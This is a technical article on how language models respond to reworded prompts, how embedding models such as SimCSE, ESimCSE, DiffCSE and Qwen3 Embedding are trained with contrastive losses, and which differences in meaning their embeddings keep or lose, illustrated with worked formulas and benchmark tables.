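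All four factors, including size, mainly stabilized interactions among few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable and improved little. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that models represent complex patterns unreliably, but the way interactions are calculated may explain part of the instability. An interaction among two words combines four outputs, while one among ten combines 1,024. If a new template shifted each output by an independent random amount, the ten-word interaction would typically change 16 times as much as the two-word one. The formula also works for any function of the words, so an exact match with the model's output doesn't show that the model computes its answer this way.

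### A weak signal for the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for parts of a model that respond to the task itself. They studied attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and converted each head's output into the words it favours. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head favoured "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after the examples "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average across 17 simple tasks, 73% of these task-describing heads were the same for instructions and examples.

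Prompts that led to wrong answers activated these heads less strongly. To test whether the weaker activation caused the errors, Yang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs in failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones. This corrected some of the wrong answers. The test is more informative than copying a hidden state from a twin prompt, because an average over many prompts contains information about the task without the particular answer. However, the heads' effect varied widely between tasks, and most of the tasks were as simple as naming a capital or an antonym.

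A weak task signal can lead a model to answer with the wrong association. When asked for the maker of the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*, a model might give the film's name instead of "Dodge". An ambiguous example in the prompt can cause similar errors. After "Hwasong-6: North Korea", where "North Korea" could be the missile's maker or its country, the model answered "America". More examples usually strengthened the heads, which may be one reason few-shot prompts reduce sensitivity.

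If some prompts produce weaker internal signals than others, a fragile answer might be detectable before the model gives it. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested this on physics questions, each presented in four ways. A classifier that used a middle layer of a Qwen model ranked a sensitive question above a stable one 76% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The figure was still 74% after correcting for whether the model was likely to be right, so difficulty explained little of the result. A classifier that used only one version of each question reached 75%, so a tester might be able to find fragile answers without rewording anything.

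## How are embedding models trained to place paraphrases together?

A language model's hidden states mix meaning with form. To get vectors that depend mainly on meaning, engineers train the model further on pairs of texts that should match. The training moves the two vectors in each pair closer together and moves the vectors of other texts away. Most methods use similar training objectives and differ mainly in where the pairs come from.

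### The contrastive loss

For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions, so doubling the length of u would not change it. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.

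The usual training objective is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, a name introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Let h be the embedding of a text, h⁺ the embedding of its partner in the positive pair, and h₁, h₂ and so on the embeddings of other texts, called negatives. The loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(h, hⱼ)/τ)) ]

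The fraction is a softmax with similarities in place of logits and, as before, a temperature τ. It gives the probability of picking the right partner in a multiple-choice test where the negatives are the wrong options. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and there are two negatives, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing by 0.05 is the same as multiplying by 20, so the negatives contribute e¹⁰ and e⁶:

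| | Positive pair at 0.9 | Positive pair at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive term | e¹⁸ ≈ 65,660,000 | e¹² ≈ 162,755 |
| Negative at 0.5 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| Negative at 0.3 | 403 | 403 |
| Probability of the right partner | 0.9997 | 0.879 |
| Loss | 0.0003 | 0.13 |

At a temperature of 1, the two losses would be 0.80 and 0.97, so a good pair would score only slightly better than a mediocre one. A low temperature also concentrates training on the closest negatives. In the right-hand column, the negative at 0.5 receives 12% of the probability and the one at 0.3 receives 0.2%, and the loss pushes them away in proportion to those probabilities.

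The other texts in a training batch can serve as negatives, so nobody has to label any. In a batch of 64 pairs, each text has 63 negatives. But some of them may mean the same as the text, and the loss will push those away too.

### Paraphrase collections and back-translation

Early methods used existing lists of paraphrases. Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, trained on about three million phrase pairs from the Paraphrase Database, a collection that its makers extracted automatically from translated texts. Their loss compares a pair (x₁, x₂) with a single negative t, the most similar other phrase in the batch:

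max(0, δ − sim(x₁, x₂) + sim(x₁, t))

A matching term does the same for x₂. If the margin δ is 0.4 and the negative pair has a similarity of 0.5, a positive pair with a similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of zero, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.3. A positive pair stops affecting training once its similarity exceeds the negative pair's by the margin, whereas under InfoNCE it always has a small effect.

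Wieting and colleagues tested their embeddings on semantic textual similarity (STS). In these tests, people rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5, and the score is the correlation between their ratings and the embeddings' cosine similarities, usually multiplied by 100. The simplest model, which averages word vectors, beat the best recurrent network by 16.5 points on average. Averaging ignores word order, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" get the same vector. The model's success suggests that the tests depended heavily on which words the sentences contained.

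Sentence pairs turned out to be more useful than phrase pairs for training sentence embeddings. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, produced sentence pairs by back-translation, scaling up a method from *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext* (2017). They started with 51 million Czech sentences that already had English translations, many of them film subtitles, and machine-translated the Czech to get a second English version of each sentence.

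One of the resulting pairs is "so, what's half an hour?" and "half an hour won't kill you". Both could serve the same purpose in a film, but their truth conditions differ. To measure the noise, two annotators rated 500 pairs, 100 from each of five ranges of an automatic similarity score. In the top range, 86 of the 100 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details. In the bottom range, 92 weren't equivalent at all. Wieting and Gimpel estimate that the dataset contains about 30 million strong paraphrases, somewhat more than half the total.

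They also made the negatives harder. The most similar sentence in a batch of 100 may still have little to do with the original, so they pooled several batches, found the closest negative in the pool for each sentence, and then split the pool back into batches for training. Larger pools gave consistently better scores.

### Entailment pairs and contradictions

*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) compared several sources of training pairs using the same loss and the same model, BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. Natural language inference data worked best. Annotators create this data by reading a sentence, called the premise, and writing one sentence that must be true if the premise is, one that might be true and one that must be false. The premise and the sentence that must be true form an entailment pair.

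| Positive pairs | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions from the website Quora | 134,000 | 81.8 |
| Two captions of the same photograph | 318,000 | 81.4 |
| Back-translations from ParaNMT | 5 million | 78.7 |
| Premise and entailed sentence | 314,000 | 84.9 |
| Premise and possibly true sentence | 314,000 | 82.9 |
| Premise and contradicting sentence | 314,000 | 77.6 |

The scores are Spearman correlations on the development set of one STS benchmark, STS-B. All runs used the final SimCSE model's settings, which may have put the other sources at a disadvantage.

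Entailment is looser than paraphrase because it needs to hold in only one direction. "Two dogs are running on a beach" entails "There are animals outdoors", but not the reverse. Gao and colleagues suggest that entailment pairs work well because people wrote them and because the two sentences share fewer words. Word overlap is 39% in the entailment pairs, compared with 55% in ParaNMT and 60% in the Quora questions. A model matching sentences that share few words can't rely on word overlap alone.

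The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where training the model to place a sentence next to its contradiction gave almost the same score as training it on five million back-translations. A sentence and its contradiction usually share a topic, so much of the STS score must come from separating topics. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a claim from its denial.

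Gao and colleagues then used the contradictions as hard negatives, meaning negatives that resemble the original text. They added a term for each contradiction's similarity to the bottom of the fraction in the loss. In the earlier example, a contradiction with a similarity of 0.85 raises the loss for the positive pair at 0.9 from 0.0003 to 0.31, which gives a strong training signal to separate the two. Adding the hard negatives raised the score from 84.9 to 86.2. Temperature had a much larger effect, and raising it from 0.05 to 1 lowered the score to 64.0.

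### Encoding the same sentence twice

Gao and colleagues also found a way to train without any paraphrases. They used dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. Engineers normally use it to stop a network from depending too much on any one value. Because the zeros fall in different places each time, the same sentence produces a slightly different embedding on each pass, and these two embeddings can serve as the positive pair. The procedure is as follows:

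1. Take a batch of 64 sentences from a sample of one million from English Wikipedia.
2. Run every sentence through BERT twice with a dropout rate of 0.1, using a new random pattern of zeros, or mask, each time.
3. Apply the contrastive loss with the two embeddings of each sentence as the positive pair and the other 63 sentences as negatives.
4. After one pass through the million sentences, switch dropout off and use the model normally.

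BERT's hidden states scored an average of 56.7 over seven STS test sets with no further training. The best earlier method without labelled pairs scored 72.1, and SimCSE trained on dropout pairs scored 76.3. When trained on entailment pairs and contradictions instead, SimCSE reached 81.6, compared with 79.4 for the best earlier method of that kind. The dropout version still used some human judgments, because Gao and colleagues tested the model on STS-B's human-rated development set every 250 steps and kept the best version.

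The result depends strongly on how much the two embeddings differ:

| Dropout rate | Score on STS-B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.1 |
| 0.01 | 72.6 |
| 0.05 | 81.1 |
| 0.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.15 | 81.4 |
| 0.2 | 80.5 |
| 0.5 | 71.0 |
| 0.1, with the same mask for both copies | 43.6 |

Without dropout, or with the same dropout mask for both copies, the two embeddings are identical. Their similarity is already 1, so the loss can only push different sentences apart.

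Changing the words instead worked less well. Deleting one random word from a copy gave a score of 75.9, and replacing one with a synonym gave 77.4. Deleting 30% of the words lowered the score to 68.2. A likely reason is that changing one word can change the meaning. If the deleted word is "not", the loss trains the model to give a statement and its negation the same vector. Dropout avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged.

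### Alignment and uniformity

It is less obvious why matching a sentence with itself should help a model match different sentences. Two measures from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, help to explain it. Let f(x) be the embedding of x, scaled to length 1. Alignment is the average distance within positive pairs, usually squared:

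alignment = average of ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖²

Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings of all texts spread over the available directions. For randomly chosen texts x and y,

uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)

Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × their cosine, so a positive pair with a cosine of 0.9 has a squared distance of 0.2. If every text had the same embedding, alignment would be a perfect 0, but uniformity would also be 0, its worst value. If all embeddings were at right angles to each other, uniformity would be −4. A model could achieve that by giving texts directions unrelated to their meaning, so neither measure is enough by itself.

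Wang and Isola prove that the contrastive loss rewards both. As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) × average of f(x) · f(x⁺) + average over x of log [average over y of exp(f(x) · f(y)/τ)]

The first term is lowest when every positive pair has the same embedding, and the second when the embeddings are perfectly uniform over the sphere, if the model can achieve that. With a finite set of training texts the two goals conflict, because perfect alignment gives all versions of each text the same point, and a finite number of points can't cover the sphere evenly.

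Gao and colleagues tracked alignment and uniformity during training, measuring alignment on sentence pairs that people had rated above 4 out of 5 for similarity. BERT starts with good alignment but poor uniformity, because its embeddings occupy a narrow cone of directions. All the versions they tracked spread the embeddings out. Paraphrases also drifted apart when training used no dropout or the same dropout mask for both copies of a sentence, but they stayed about as close as before when the masks differed. Deleting a word brought paraphrases closer together, but it spread the embeddings out less and had a lower final score than using different masks.

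Dropout therefore seems to preserve similarities that BERT had already learned. To keep the two copies of a sentence together, the model has to give nearly the same embedding to slightly different internal states. Paraphrases often already have similar internal states, so they probably tend to stay together while unrelated sentences move apart. This would also explain why the dropout rate matters, since too little noise would not help keep paraphrases together and too much would destroy the information that distinguishes one sentence from another. To bring paraphrases closer than BERT already places them, the model needs training pairs of different sentences, and adding entailment pairs did improve alignment.

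### The length shortcut

The contrastive loss rewards any feature that the two members of a positive pair share and the negatives lack, even if it is unrelated to meaning. In *ESimCSE*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) noticed that length is such a feature. The two copies of a sentence always have the same number of tokens, while other sentences usually have a different number. BERT's input includes each token's position, so the model can partly identify the matching copy by its length.

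Wu and colleagues tested whether this affects the finished model by dividing STS pairs into those whose lengths differed by at most three and those whose lengths differed by more. They compared SimCSE's similarities with the human ratings, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The average difference was 18.2 for the pairs of similar length and 16.3 for the others.

ESimCSE modifies SimCSE by randomly repeating words or parts of words in one of the two copies of a sentence. "I like this apple" might become "I like like this apple", which is longer but means the same. SimCSE rated a sentence 0.99 similar to a version with repeated words and 0.32 similar to a version with deleted words. ESimCSE also uses more negatives by keeping embeddings from recent batches in a queue. A second copy of the model computes these embeddings, and its weights slowly follow those of the first so that older embeddings stay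 comparable with new ones.

The average score over the seven STS test sets rose from 76.3 to 78.3 with the standard-size BERT. Three other models gained between 0.6 and 0.9 points. On the development set, repetition alone added 1.6 points, the queue alone added 1.5, and the two together added 2.4.

The evidence that length caused the problem is mixed. The gap between the two groups fell from 1.8 to 0.7, and the number of test sets on which similar-length pairs had the larger difference fell from six to three. But both differences grew, to 22.4 and 21.7. This didn't hurt the STS score, because a general upward shift in similarity doesn't affect a rank correlation. Training on batches of sentences with similar lengths should also remove most of the shortcut, but it brought little or no improvement when Wu and colleagues tried it. They blame the reduced variety within each batch, but repetition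 may also help partly by making the two copies less alike.

A similar shortcut might explain why identical masks score 43.6, far below the 71.1 for no dropout. If the two copies of a sentence share a mask and other sentences have different ones, the model can match the copies by traces of the mask, which doesn't help once dropout is turned off.

### How leading models build their pairs

Today's embedding models start from much larger language models than BERT. Their developers usually train them in two stages, first on a huge number of noisy pairs and then on fewer, better pairs with hard negatives. In the first stage, *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired the titles of web pages with passages from the same pages. This stage raised the average score on MTEB Multilingual, a collection of over 100 embedding tasks, from 30.6 to 48.9, and the finished model scored 68.3.

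Many of the pairs used to train these models, such as a title and a passage or a question and its answer, match for a particular purpose, such as search, but don't mean the same thing. Developers therefore often put a short description of the task before the text. Two questions about flat tyres might be close together when the instruction is to find similar questions, while an instruction to find answers should bring each of them close to a repair guide.

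Language models now write many of the training pairs. For *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to generate about 150 million pairs. To create a search pair, they gave the model a document and five descriptions of people who might be interested in that document. The model picked a person, a type of question and a level of difficulty. They then prompted it to write a query from that person's point of view, in a specified language and length. This produces more varied queries than asking for a question about the document. They used other prompts to generate translations, classification examples and pairs of similar sentences.

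Zhang and colleagues used all 150 million pairs in the first stage. For the second, they kept about 12 million with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and added 7 million labelled pairs. The filter removes many bad pairs, but it probably also removes good paraphrases whose embeddings aren't yet similar, which are the most useful for training. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 64.3 on the multilingual tasks with the full training, 61.2 without synthetic data and 58.5 with synthetic data alone.

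Synthetic data can help more where real examples are scarce. Lee and colleagues had Gemini write training examples for tasks such as recognising the emotion in a text, and the average score on four classification tests rose from 57.6 to 75.2. They also used Gemini to remove wrong pairs from existing search data in 18 languages, which raised the average score across those languages from 59.8 to 63.7.

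Hard negatives need similar care, because a text that closely resembles the right answer may itself be a right answer. Lee and colleagues first trained a model without hard negatives and used it to find each query's nearest passages. Gemini then rated how well each passage answered the query, and the lowest-rated one became the hard negative, since it was close to the query in the embedding space but unlikely to be a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler rule that ignores any negative whose similarity exceeds that of the positive pair by more than 0.1. If the positive pair is at 0.6, the rule drops a negative at 0.75 from the loss as a probable match, but it would miss a true paraphrase at 0.65.

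*EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model (308 million parameters) trained with two terms added to the contrastive loss. The first is the average squared dot product between the embeddings of different texts in a batch, which spreads embeddings out much as Wang and Isola's uniformity measure does. The second trains the small model to reproduce the vectors of the larger Gemini Embedding, including those for hard negatives. The small model can thus learn how far apart two similar texts should be, whereas ordinary training pairs are only labelled as matching or not.

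The newest models apply the same methods to other media. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on text, images, audio and video, so a positive pair can be a photograph and its caption. The multilingual text score rose only from 68.4 to 69.9, and its sentence-similarity component stayed at 79.4. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports 67.9 for an 8-billion-parameter model that also handles images, slightly below the 70.6 of the text-only Qwen3 model of the same size.

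Synthetic text can also create shortcuts. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) reports that hard negatives written by language models have recognisable traits that embedding models learn to exploit. If the positives are real passages and the hard negatives are machine-written, a model can lower its loss by detecting machine-written text, much as SimCSE could by detecting length. Choosing hard negatives from real passages, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids this difference. A survey, *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), cites researchers who advise against synthetic data for narrow subjects unless real data is very limited. They recommend good existing datasets and carefully chosen hard negatives instead.

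## Which differences in meaning do embeddings keep and which do they lose?

Training on positive pairs makes an embedding model insensitive to whatever differs within them, so wrongly pairing texts with different meanings can make it insensitive to those differences. In tests, many current models distinguish sentences that differ by a negation or swapped roles, but shared wording often affects similarity more. Most changes of number barely affect the embedding.

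### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe positive pairs as links in a graph. They worked with images, where a positive pair is two altered copies, or views, of one picture. Every possible view is a point in the graph. The link between views x and x′ has a weight equal to the probability of drawing them as a pair:

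w(x, x′) = average over examples e of P(x | e) × P(x′ | e)

P(x | e) is the probability that example e produces view x. Two crops of the same cat photograph are linked, while a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog almost never are. Pictures of two very different cats may still be connected through a chain of intermediate pictures.

HaoChen and colleagues use a variant of the contrastive loss:

L = −2 × average of f(x) · f(x⁺) + average of (f(x) · f(x⁻))²

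Here x⁺ is another view of the same example and x⁻ is a view of a randomly chosen example. Minimising this loss is provably equivalent to spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a graph into densely linked groups. Views in the same group get similar vectors, even if they never appeared as a pair.

The same reasoning applies to text. "The dog bit the man", "The man was bitten by the dog" and "It was the dog that bit the man" share one meaning, while "The man bit the dog" and "The dog was bitten by the man" share another. Suppose the training data link every sentence to the others with the same meaning. To make a positive pair, the trainer picks a link at random and draws each member of the pair at random from the two linked sentences. If the embeddings have two dimensions, the loss is lowest when sentences with the same meaning have a cosine of 1 and sentences with different meanings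 have a cosine of 0.

Now add one wrong link, between "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". An automatic paraphrase collector that relied on shared words could easily make this mistake. Solving for the new minimum gives these cosines with "The dog bit the man":

| Other sentence | Without the wrong link | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The man was bitten by the dog | 1 | 0.91 |
| The man bit the dog | 0 | 0.46 |
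| The dog was bitten by the man | 0 | 0.28 |

The last sentence moved closer to "The dog bit the man" even though the two were never paired. The wrong link also pushed two true paraphrases slightly apart.

HaoChen and colleagues also prove that, if the embedding has enough dimensions, a linear classifier that predicts the class from it has an error rate of at most about α/ρ², ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Here α measures how often a view's class is ambiguous because different classes share that view. The connectedness of each class is measured by ρ, which is small if part of a class has few links to the rest. Good training pairs therefore create many links between texts with the same meaning and very few between texts with different meanings.

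Each of SimCSE's dropout pairs contains the same sentence twice, so the pairs don't link different sentences. If a model could give any vector to any sentence and all sentences were equally common, swapping two sentences' vectors would not change the average loss, because each copy would still match its partner. The loss therefore gives no advantage to placing paraphrases together. They must end up close because of what BERT learned earlier and because the network tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. That tendency also keeps a sentence close to its negation, since the two share nearly all their words.

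### Negation and swapped roles

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is the best-known early test of this problem. It contains 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words, but only some are paraphrases. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" differ in meaning. The researchers made the pairs by swapping words and by back-translation, and human raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Leading models trained on earlier paraphrase data scored below 40%, worse than random guessing, presumably because they relied on word overlap. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised their accuracy to 85%.

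*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of 29 embedding models. A program converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changes one part of the graph and turns it back into text. The result is a foil, a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. "The snake bites the tiger" should be closer to "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" than to the foil "The tiger bites the snake". The models got this wrong for 31% of foils that replaced a word with its opposite, 29% of those that added a negation and 21% of those that swapped roles.

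The results depended heavily on the wording of the true paraphrases. When these shared most of their words with the original, the embedding model LaBSE had the best combined score, 0.97. With freer paraphrases written by ChatGPT, it scored 0.54, and several models scored below 0.5. So a model can do well on the easier version of the test by matching words.

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) largely removed this influence by using translations, which usually share few words with the English sentences they are compared with. They edited an English sentence as in *Sentence Smith* to make a foil, then checked whether the original sentence's translation was closer to the original or to the foil. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for five of the 17 models, averaged over about 200 languages. Guessing would give 50%.

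| Model | Negation | Swapped roles | Opposite word | More general word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 large (instruct) | 94.5 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| LaBSE | 89.6 | 90.3 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88.0 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 87.1 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 70.4 |

Negation was the easiest change for most models to detect here, although it was among the hardest in *Sentence Smith*. LaBSE came second overall, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, perhaps partly because its developers trained it to match translations. Scores were lower for languages with less training data, so some of the errors must reflect weak knowledge of those languages rather than insensitivity to meaning.

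Accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although each foil changed only one sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an extreme example of the difficulty with longer text. Negating a 44-word sentence about Fulbright grants gave a higher cosine similarity with the original (0.98) than changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" (0.96).

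### Wording against meaning

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured the effects of wording and meaning separately. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they change most of the words when they rephrase it. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared 72% of its words with the original and a full rewording shared 6%. A test built from such examples can't show whether a model is responding to meaning or to wording.

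Frias therefore wrote four variants of each instruction: a paraphrase and a reversal of its meaning, each in both similar and different wording. The score was the probability that a paraphrase had a higher cosine similarity to the original than a reversal did. When the paraphrases used different wording and the reversals used similar wording, the score was zero in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal was closer to the original than every paraphrase. When both shared the same amount of wording with the original, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best models scored 0.79–0.90 at separating reversals from paraphrases that shared many words with the original. These models respond to meaning, but a large difference in wording can outweigh it. The test had only ten pairs of each kind per task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

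Such errors matter when software uses a fixed cosine threshold as a safety check. Frias examined a program meant to raise an alarm when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The program missed all 56 harmful changes. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", but the two instructions had a cosine of 0.96, and the alarm was set to sound only below 0.60. The program's embedding model was a poor choice, since it scored near chance even with equal overlap.

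An embedding can keep a difference in meaning even when the cosine between two texts is high. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied the text embeddings of models that match images to captions. Adding "not" moved the embedding by 31% of its length, and the shifts were in similar directions for different words (their average cosine was 0.62). If two vectors of length 1 are 0.31 apart, their cosine is 0.95. The negation can therefore be present in the vector, where a trained classifier might find it, but have little effect on a similarity search.

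More suitable training data could help embeddings distinguish negated or hedged statements from plain ones. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes fine-tuning on groups of three texts, written by a language model, that contrast these kinds of statement. The groups provide negative examples that share wording but differ in meaning, which embeddings would otherwise place close together.

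### Numbers

"Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" answers the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake" doesn't. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions of this kind, each with two answers that differed only in a number. They repeated the test with the numbers in 17 other formats. Average accuracy across all the formats was 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

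The number format made a large difference. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53.7% with whole numbers from 1 to 999, 52.3% with four-digit numbers and 69.9% with single-digit percentages such as "8%". Guessing on 1,000 questions would usually score between 47% and 53%, so the result for four-digit numbers is no evidence of ability.

However, an embedding could record "20" accurately and still fail this test. The model has to place a question about "over 15%" closer to 20% than to 5%, so the cosine must reflect a comparison. Always ranking larger numbers higher wouldn't help, because half the questions asked for values above a limit and half for values below it. Frias's results suggest that embeddings can have trouble with numbers even when no comparison is needed, since changed quantities were among the edits that the safety program's embedding model registered least.

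### Searching with a reworded query

Embedding search compares a query's vector with stored document vectors, so rewording the query can change the results. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, measured this effect with nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. On MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, paraphrasing lowered the score by 13–20%, depending on the model, and replacing a word with a synonym lowered it by 22–27%. On HotpotQA, paraphrasing lowered it by only about 3%.

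Query length may explain much of this gap. MS MARCO queries average 6 words and HotpotQA queries 17.6, so one changed word is a larger part of a typical MS MARCO query. The synonym figures probably overstate the effect of a true synonym. In one example, the program changed "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which is ungrammatical.

Embedding models have improved more clearly at handling misspellings. On MS MARCO, a typo reduced the score of Contriever, an older model, by about 42%, but Qwen3-Embedding and two similar models lost only 6–12%. Training on large amounts of messy web text may have helped, though the study doesn't establish this.

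Rewording a query can hurt embedding search more than word-based search, even though embeddings are meant to capture meaning rather than exact wording. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compared embedding search with SPLADE, which matches weighted words. A conversational rewording lowered the embedding search's score by 11.6% and SPLADE's by 2.3%, while a semi-technical version lowered them by 9.9% and 14.2%. A version full of keywords raised both scores slightly.

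### When the instruction changes

In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with about 50 different instructions placed before the query, such as "Retrieve text based on user query". On a set of science questions, instructions that suited the task made up only one to four of every seven top-ranked instructions, depending on the model. For one of the strongest models, a string of random letters was among the best instructions. Relevant instructions did better as a group for seven of the eight models, but many irrelevant ones did just as well. *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (2026) likewise reports that GritLM-7B was largely insensitive to the exact wording of its instruction.

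This stability is useful when two instructions mean the same thing, but it is a fault when they ask for different things. Myntti and colleagues tested whether models follow an instruction to find the answer to a question by adding a paraphrase of each question, which would be a wrong result, to the documents being searched. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right answer first for 72.4% of questions before the paraphrases were added and for 1.4% afterward. Adding unrelated questions instead lowered the figure only to 68.5%. The model had learned to place paraphrases close together and did so even when it should have ranked an answer first.

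They then fine-tuned the model on both tasks. They treated a question and its paraphrase as a positive pair when the instruction was to find similar text, and as a negative pair when it was to find an answer. After this training, the model ranked the right answer first for 47.0% of questions with the paraphrases present and 70.6% without them. Training on suitable pairs can partly teach a model to follow its instruction.

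### DiffCSE

Most contrastive methods train a model to ignore certain changes and say nothing about the others. Chuang, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *DiffCSE*, train it to ignore dropout noise and also to keep a record of changed words. The second part works as follows:

1. Hide some of the words in a sentence and have a small language model fill the gaps, which may produce different words.
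2. Give the edited sentence to a second network, the discriminator, together with the embedding of the original sentence.
3. Train the discriminator to say which words have changed, and adjust the embedding so that it helps with this task.

The total loss is the contrastive loss plus a weight λ times the discriminator's loss. After training, only the embedding model remains in use.

Chuang and colleagues describe this as equivariance. If T is an edit to a text x, an embedding f is equivariant when

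f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

for some matching change T′ to the vector. Invariance is the special case in which T′ changes nothing. DiffCSE aims for invariance to dropout and a predictable response to replaced words.

With BERT, DiffCSE averaged 78.5 on the similarity tests, compared with 76.3 for SimCSE. Removing the contrastive loss, which pulls matching copies together, lowered the score on STS-B by 30%, so recording edits alone is not enough. *D2CSE* (Lee, 2023) later combined both tasks in a single language model and trained only about 1% as many parameters.

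DiffCSE's higher score doesn't show that it handles negation or swapped roles better. ESimCSE gained almost as much by repeating words, and these tests depend heavily on topic. DiffCSE's discriminator also counts every replaced word as a change, even when "large" replaces "big", so training encourages the embedding to record wording as well as meaning. The discriminator can use this information wherever it is in the vector, so the information may have little effect on cosine similarity.

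### Too little invariance or too much

A model with too little invariance separates paraphrases, so a search can miss a page that uses different words, while too much invariance gives nearly the same vector to texts that mean different things. The bound α/ρ² reflects both problems, because ρ rises when links strengthen the connections within a meaning and α rises when links connect it to other meanings.

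HaoChen and colleagues show that random noise can work well as an alteration if the classes are far apart. More noise better connects examples within each class, and links between classes stay extremely rare until the noise is about as large as the gap between them. Text often has no such gap, because deleting a single "not" can link sentences with opposite meanings.

Adjusting the cosine cutoff doesn't solve the problem either. A cutoff of 0.97 would have caught the reversed drug instruction, but it would also have rejected some of the faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.87 and 0.99 in Frias's tests of that program. At least one harmful change scored 0.9997, higher than any faithful rewrite, so any cutoff that caught it would have rejected all of them too.

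## Can training make a language model answer reworded prompts alike?

Corrections such as PriDe adjust a model's output at each use without changing the model itself. Training can instead teach the model to give the same answer to equivalent prompts. The simplest method, and one of the most reliable, is to train on several phrasings of each instruction. Researchers have also tried penalizing inconsistency during training, which helped on familiar tasks but did little on new ones.

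### Several phrasings of each instruction

Instruction tuning trains a model on tasks with known answers. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct answer. If every example of a task uses the same template, the model may learn to depend on that template. Developers can instead present each example in several templates without changing the loss.

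*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared this approach with three more complicated ones. Sadrieh trained two small models, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and two models with 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets. He or she then tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each test dataset had 5 to 15 human-written templates. The main score was Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer in the same order.

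A companion paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), reports that training on several templates raised the score under the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B. Training for longer on a single template didn't match these gains. The larger models benefited less, and several methods lowered Llama3.1-8B's worst-template score. Across methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance.

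Part of that gap comes from the scoring. When Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of scoring written replies, the gap narrowed for every model. A model can rank the right option first under every template and still write its answer in a different form.

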